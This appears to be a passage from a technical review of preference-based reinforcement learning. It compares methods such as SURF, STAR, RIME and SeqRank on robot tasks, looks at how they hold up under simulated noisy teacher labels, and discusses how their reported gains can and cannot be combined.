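All nine methods fit a reward model to comparisons, and only LiRE changes the Bradley–Terry formula. They differ in how they deal with having few labels. REED also uses information from the environment, and ROVED uses a model trained on other data. SURF, SeqRank and LiRE get more training pairs from the labels they already have. QPA and SENIOR try to choose better comparisons to label, and STAR limits the damage when there are too few labels.

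Some of this advice conflicts, so a user can't adopt everything in the table. SURF trains the reward model to be more certain, while STAR does the opposite. QPA selects clips of the agent's latest behaviour for labelling, while LiRE works best with one long list that also contains old clips.

### SURF in other teams' experiments

Park and colleagues found that SURF beat PEBBLE on every task they tried. In the STAR experiments, Bai and colleagues found that SURF did worse on average, reaching 0.430 of soft actor-critic's score against PEBBLE's 0.531. SURF trailed PEBBLE on the walking and running robots (0.550 against 0.704) and on the robot arm (0.309 against 0.358).

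In the REED experiments by Metcalf and colleagues, SURF beat PEBBLE in nine of ten comparisons, which covered five tasks with a small and a large label budget for each. The next table collects such re-runs. The first two rows are fractions of soft actor-critic's score, which Metcalf's team averaged over the whole of training, and the third is a success rate.

| Experiments on | Tasks and labels | PEBBLE | SURF | MRN | QPA |
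|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 6 tasks, 100–4,000 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.70 | – |
| REED | 5 tasks, 50–10,000 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.52–0.57 | – |
| SENIOR | 6 arm tasks, 250 or 1,000 | 0.53 | – | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Several things could explain the disagreement over SURF:

- **Budgets.** Bai's team gave the window task 100 labels, and Park's team gave it 400. With 100 labels, the reward model may guess too badly for its guesses to help. This could account for the arm, but not for the walking and running robots, where Metcalf's team found SURF ahead with only 50 labels.
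- **Tuning.** STAR's six tasks include the three for which Park and colleagues used the stricter confidence threshold of 0.999. A re-run with 0.99 throughout would accept more doubtful guesses on these.
- **Chance.** Both teams used five runs per task, and some arm tasks vary enormously from run to run.

The choice between TD3 and soft actor-critic is an unlikely cause, because Bai's team most likely ran both SURF and PEBBLE on soft actor-critic.

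On Cheetah, two other teams found that SURF did worse than PEBBLE when labels were fairly plentiful. With 500 error-free labels, Metcalf's team measured 0.56 for SURF and 0.86 for PEBBLE. With 1,000 labels, a tenth of them wrong, Li, Kethireddy and Das measured returns of 396 for SURF and 635 for PEBBLE, a gap of more than four standard errors (*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). SURF reached about 65% of PEBBLE's score in the first case and 62% in the second, so the wrong labels probably don't explain its lower score. SURF can help when labels are scarce, but Park and colleagues' result on every task didn't hold in other teams' experiments.

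The re-runs of other methods mostly show smaller gains than the original papers. MRN's large lead over PEBBLE in the STAR experiments isn't independent evidence, because Bai is an author of both MRN and STAR. MRN's lead is 0.06 to 0.11 in the REED experiments and one percentage point in the SENIOR experiments. QPA gained nothing on the arm. SeqRank did better, raising the average success rate from 53.7% to 61.8% when Choi and colleagues re-ran its sequential version offline with the linear score function. No independent re-runs of STAR, REED, PoLiCER or ROVED seem to have appeared.

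### B-Pref: teachers with one fault each

All the results in the table of re-runs come from error-free teachers. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues built five other teachers, each differing from the error-free one in one way. Here, R(A) is the true reward summed over segment A, H is the number of steps in a segment, and T is the number of steps in an episode.

| Teacher | Rule | Setting |
|---|---|---|
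| Stochastic | Prefers A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(β(R(B) − R(A)))) | β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer with probability ε | ε = 0.1 |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both R(A) and R(B) are below δ | δ = 0.1 × (H/T) × average return |
| Equal | Declares a tie if R(A) and R(B) differ by less than δ | The same δ |
| Myopic | Multiplies the reward at step t by γ^(H−t) before summing | γ = 0.9 |

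The threshold δ rises as the agent improves. If a Walker's average return is 600 over 1,000 steps, δ for 50-step clips is 0.1 × 0.05 × 600 = 3. At an average return of 900, it is 4.5. When δ is 3, the Skip teacher ignores a pair in which neither clip earns 3 points, and the Equal teacher labels clips that earn 30 and 32 points a tie.

The myopic teacher judges a clip mostly by its end. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight, and the first step counts less than 1% as much as the last. The teacher can therefore prefer a clip in which the Walker falls at the start and recovers over one in which it walks well but stumbles at the end.

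For the same β, the stochastic teacher's error rate depends on the benchmark's reward scale. On a Control Suite robot, a reward difference of 0.02 per step adds up to 1 over a 50-step clip, and the teacher picks the worse clip 27% of the time. Rewards for Meta-World's robot arm are ten times as large, so the equivalent difference is 0.2 per step. That adds up to 5 over a 25-step clip, and the teacher picks the worse clip 0.7% of the time.

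Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE and Preference PPO with these teachers on Walker, Quadruped, button pressing and sweeping, with ten runs each. Both methods coped well with ties and skipped queries, but often did poorly with the Mistake and stochastic teachers. On Quadruped, the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than the error-free teacher that most papers use. This is probably because the error-free teacher must pick a winner even when two clips are almost equal, and the loss then pushes their predicted rewards apart as strongly as if one clip showed walking and the other a fall.

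Lee and colleagues also tried to improve on uncertainty sampling, which had worked best on Quadruped, by picking the most varied of the uncertain pairs. This did no better than uncertainty sampling alone.

B-Pref also contains an early test of label smoothing, which is half of STAR. To protect PEBBLE from the Mistake teacher's errors, Lee and colleagues replaced the labels 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, the same values STAR uses by default. This helped only marginally with 500 labels on Walker. Four years later, Bai and colleagues found a clear benefit with an error-free teacher and mostly fewer labels. Both results make sense if smoothing helps a reward model that has too few labels but doesn't help it identify wrong ones. Neither result is a reason to expect STAR to be robust to mistakes.

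### Errors that depend on the clips

The Mistake teacher is as likely to prefer a fall to a walk as to confuse two similar walks. People aren't. Li and colleagues therefore simulated teachers whose errors depend on what the clips show:

| Kind of error | Which labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| Uniform | Any label, with the same probability |
| Similarity | Labels on clips with similar states, measured directly or after an encoder has compressed them |
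| Magnitude | Labels on clips that differ in the size of the motor torques |
| Margin | Labels on the pairs whose total predicted rewards are closest |
| Hybrid | Labels on pairs that score high on margin and on similarity or magnitude combined |
| Adversarial | Labels whose wrong answer fits the reward model's prediction best |

They set the share of wrong labels to 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, and ran each combination five times. The budgets were 1,000 labels on Walker and Cheetah, 4,000 on Quadruped, and 20,000 to 80,000 on three arm tasks.

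Their main subject was *RIME*, a 2024 method by Cheng and colleagues that extends PEBBLE with a filter for wrong labels. RIME compares each label with the reward model's prediction, keeps labels that roughly agree, and reverses those that strongly contradict it. ROVED sorts its vision-language labels in much the same way.

The filter can recognise a uniform error on an easy pair. If the reward model gives the better clip a probability of 0.99, a wrong label stands out with a divergence of −ln 0.01 = 4.6. Margin errors fall on pairs that the model rates about equal, where wrong and correct labels both have a divergence of about −ln 0.5 = 0.69, so no threshold can separate them.

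With 10% wrong labels, RIME's average return was lower than with uniform errors in 20 of 24 combinations of task and error type. With 20% it was lower in only 11 of 24, and over all four levels in 65 of 96. These comparisons aren't independent, because eight error types are compared with each uniform result, so one lucky set of uniform runs affects eight comparisons. Li and colleagues also tried several mixtures for the magnitude hybrid at each level and report the one they call optimal, which may exaggerate the hybrid's harm.

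The next table shows returns averaged over uniform errors and the seven other error types that Li and colleagues tested with all four methods. *RUNE* adds an exploration bonus to PEBBLE wherever the learned reward is uncertain.

| Robot, share of wrong labels | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 10% | 811 | 574 | 847 | 831 |
| Walker, 30% | 327 | 132 | 327 | 455 |
| Cheetah, 10% | 585 | 384 | 644 | 585 |
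| Cheetah, 30% | 412 | 186 | 427 | 372 |
| Quadruped, 10% | 264 | 220 | 269 | 472 |
| Quadruped, 30% | 141 | 151 | 122 | 201 |

RIME failed worst on Cheetah. With 40% of the labels wrong, its return was 309 for uniform errors, 2 for margin errors and almost 0 for the hybrid of margin and similarity errors. Plain PEBBLE scored 188 with margin errors and 280 with the hybrid, and it beat RIME on Cheetah at every error level for both types.

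Li and colleagues conclude that methods without a filter can outperform RIME in most settings. Their evidence is that RIME was not the best of the four methods in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. But if all four were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time, so RIME did better than that on Walker and Quadruped. RIME also had a higher return than PEBBLE in 62 of 96 combinations, including 28 of 32 on Quadruped. On the arm it usually won by a wide margin. The study shows that the filter fails against certain errors, but most users would still be better off with it.

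The same study also tested labels from vision-language models. In a pole-balancing task, the smallest of three Qwen models answered 46% of the queries wrongly, yet the agent's return was −201, compared with −2,237 for the same share of uniform errors. Most of the model's errors were on nearly identical images, where a wrong answer does little damage. The larger models made fewer errors, but agents trained on their labels did worse than agents trained with equally frequent uniform errors. Li and colleagues ran these experiments only once, so the difference may be chance. In a robot-football task, the models answered 30% to 46% of the queries wrongly, and no agent learned to score goals.

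### Which additions are most exposed to wrong labels

SURF has the most direct evidence against it. Li and colleagues suggest that its pseudo-labels amplify the teacher's errors, and the Walker results fit this. When uniform errors rose from 10% to 30%, SURF's return fell from 716 to 93, while PEBBLE's fell from 864 to 535. On the arm tasks, however, SURF beat PEBBLE in eight of nine comparisons with 10% to 30% uniform errors, and its return on the hammering task with 30% errors was more than twice as high. This may be because the arm tasks had at least 20,000 labels, enough for the correct ones to outweigh the wrong ones before the model starts generating pseudo-labels. It's hard to tell how much of SURF's weakness on Walker comes from the wrong labels, because there are no error-free runs for comparison.

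SeqRank and LiRE can turn one wrong answer into several wrong pairs, so uniform errors should harm them more than confusion between similar clips does. Li and colleagues didn't test either method.

QPA may increase the number of wrong labels, because clips from the last ten episodes of a steady walker look much alike and people err most on similar clips. SENIOR favors clips that show movement in different directions, which should have the opposite effect. Neither effect would show up in tests with a scripted teacher that never errs. *PB²* (2025), which compares PEBBLE, RUNE, QPA and RIME with a new method, uses a more suitable teacher that answers at random when two returns are within a set percentage of each other. B-Pref's Equal teacher would declare a tie in that case.

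REED seems less vulnerable to wrong labels, since it still outperformed PEBBLE when a tenth of the labels were wrong. Like RIME's filter, ROVED's accepts wrong labels on pairs that the reward model rates about equal.

If the kind of error is known, the pairs most likely to be mislabelled can be left out of training. On Walker with similarity errors, Li and colleagues trained RIME on only the half of the pairs least likely to be mislabelled. This worked better than using all of them when 30% or 40% of the labels were wrong. But it discards half of the teacher's answers, so it would take fewer labels to avoid asking about such similar pairs in the first place.

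### Why the percentages can't be ranked or added

The papers' headline gains are measured in different ways. STAR's 34.8% is an increase in the average fraction of soft actor-critic's score that it reaches. SeqRank's 29.0% is an increase in the sum of five returns. ROVED's 50% to 80% is a reduction in labels, and REED's tenfold saving comes from comparing its score with 50 labels to other methods' scores with 500.

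The choice of baseline matters as much. STAR's 34.8% is its lead over MRN. Its lead over PEBBLE in the same experiment is 77% (0.941 against 0.531). In points rather than per cent, the leads are 24 and 41.

The same baseline can do better or worse on the same task in different papers, and a new method looks better when the baseline it is compared with happens to do badly. For opening a window, the scripted teacher gave 100 labels in the STAR paper, 400 in the SURF paper, 1,000 in the SeqRank paper and 2,500 in the original PEBBLE paper. Park and colleagues' PEBBLE agents succeeded about half the time with 400 labels. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, MRN, which is supposed to be better than PEBBLE, succeeded only 56% of the time with 1,000.

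Combining the gains reported for different methods can give implausible scores. MRN reached 0.698 of the true-reward score in the STAR experiments. If STAR's 34.8% and SeqRank's 25.0% on the arm both applied in full, the score would be 0.698 × 1.348 × 1.25 = 1.18 times that of an agent trained on the true reward. STAR alone already averaged 1.000 on the arm, which leaves no room for a second gain of the same size.

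### What happens when additions are combined

In the available tests, gains combine unpredictably. The table gives each gain over the version with neither addition. The Cheetah figures are returns, and the rest are percentage points of success.

| Experiment | First addition | Second addition | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, window | Smoothing: 31 | Conservative Q: 40 | 71 | 55 |
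| STAR, Cheetah | Smoothing: 88 | Conservative Q: 118 | 206 | 222 |
| STAR, sweeping | Smoothing: 10 | Conservative Q: 18 | 28 | 40 |
| LiRE, eight arm tasks, 300 epochs | Lists: 5 | Linear score: 13 | 19 | 34 |
| SENIOR, six arm tasks | MRN: 1 | SENIOR: 33 | 34 | 44 |

Combining two additions can improve results by more than the sum of their separate gains if the task needs both. For example, a robot arm may still fail to sweep the object into the hole if only its reward or only its value estimates improve. The combined gain can be smaller than the sum if either addition alone fixes most of the problem.

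Only the last row combines methods from different teams. Ni and colleagues got better results from adding SENIOR to MRN than from adding it to PEBBLE, although MRN alone hardly improved on PEBBLE. On window opening, MRN with RUNE's exploration bonus beat PEBBLE with SENIOR by 78% to 68%. The base method can matter as much as the addition, so quoting one success rate for SENIOR is misleading.

Park and colleagues say SURF can be added to any preference-based method, and Bai and colleagues say the same of STAR, but neither team's main experiments on learning online from scripted labels include more than one base method. *Residual Reward Models* adds its hand-written starting reward to three methods, PEBBLE, SURF and MRN, and compares each combination with the unmodified method.

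STAR's smoothing changes the loss, SeqRank's root comparison changes the queries and REED's encoders change the network, so one program could include all three. Testing every combination would take eight versions, or 480 training runs if each version is run ten times on each of six tasks. This fuller test is practical because a scripted teacher provides labels for free, but no one seems to have done it.

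### What the tests with people measured

The human trials differ too much to rank the methods:

| Test | Who gave the labels | Amount | What the team measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | The authors | 50 or 200 labels per behaviour | Videos |
| STAR, online | Not described | 50 labels per behaviour | Videos |
| QPA | Two people from the team | 100 labels | Learning curve, videos |
| LiRE | One author | 200 labels per method | Success rate |
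| SeqRank | 35 participants | 20 or 200 labels each | Reward, satisfaction |
| Groupwise comparison | 10 people with experience in reinforcement learning | 21 minutes per interface | Return, wrong labels, ratings |
| *Residual Reward Models* | 5 volunteers | 400 queries | Success rate |

In the first four tests, the labels came from the researchers themselves or from people the paper doesn't describe. Only the last three clearly involved outside participants, and each compared its own method with a baseline. None compared any two of the additions in this section's first table.

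The groupwise study is especially useful because it measured how often people answered wrongly. The rate for ordinary pairs was 12.8%, close to the 10% of B-Pref's Mistake teacher and to the lowest error level in Li and colleagues' experiments. Results with 10% wrong labels are therefore probably the most relevant to practice, at least for a simple task and experienced teachers, and assuming an error-free teacher is probably too optimistic. People's errors probably also cluster on similar clips. Li and colleagues found that non-uniform errors hurt RIME most consistently at their lowest error level.

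Differences in answering time per query could also change which method takes the least total labeling time. A method that needs 20% more labels would still take 16% less time overall if people spent 30% less time on each query (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84), as they might with SeqRank's repeated clips.

Timing people on two methods wouldn't take many hours of labeling. At three to five seconds per label, 400 labels take 20 to 33 minutes. If twenty people each trained agents with both methods, they would spend a combined 13 to 22 hours labeling, plus time waiting for the agents to train between sessions.
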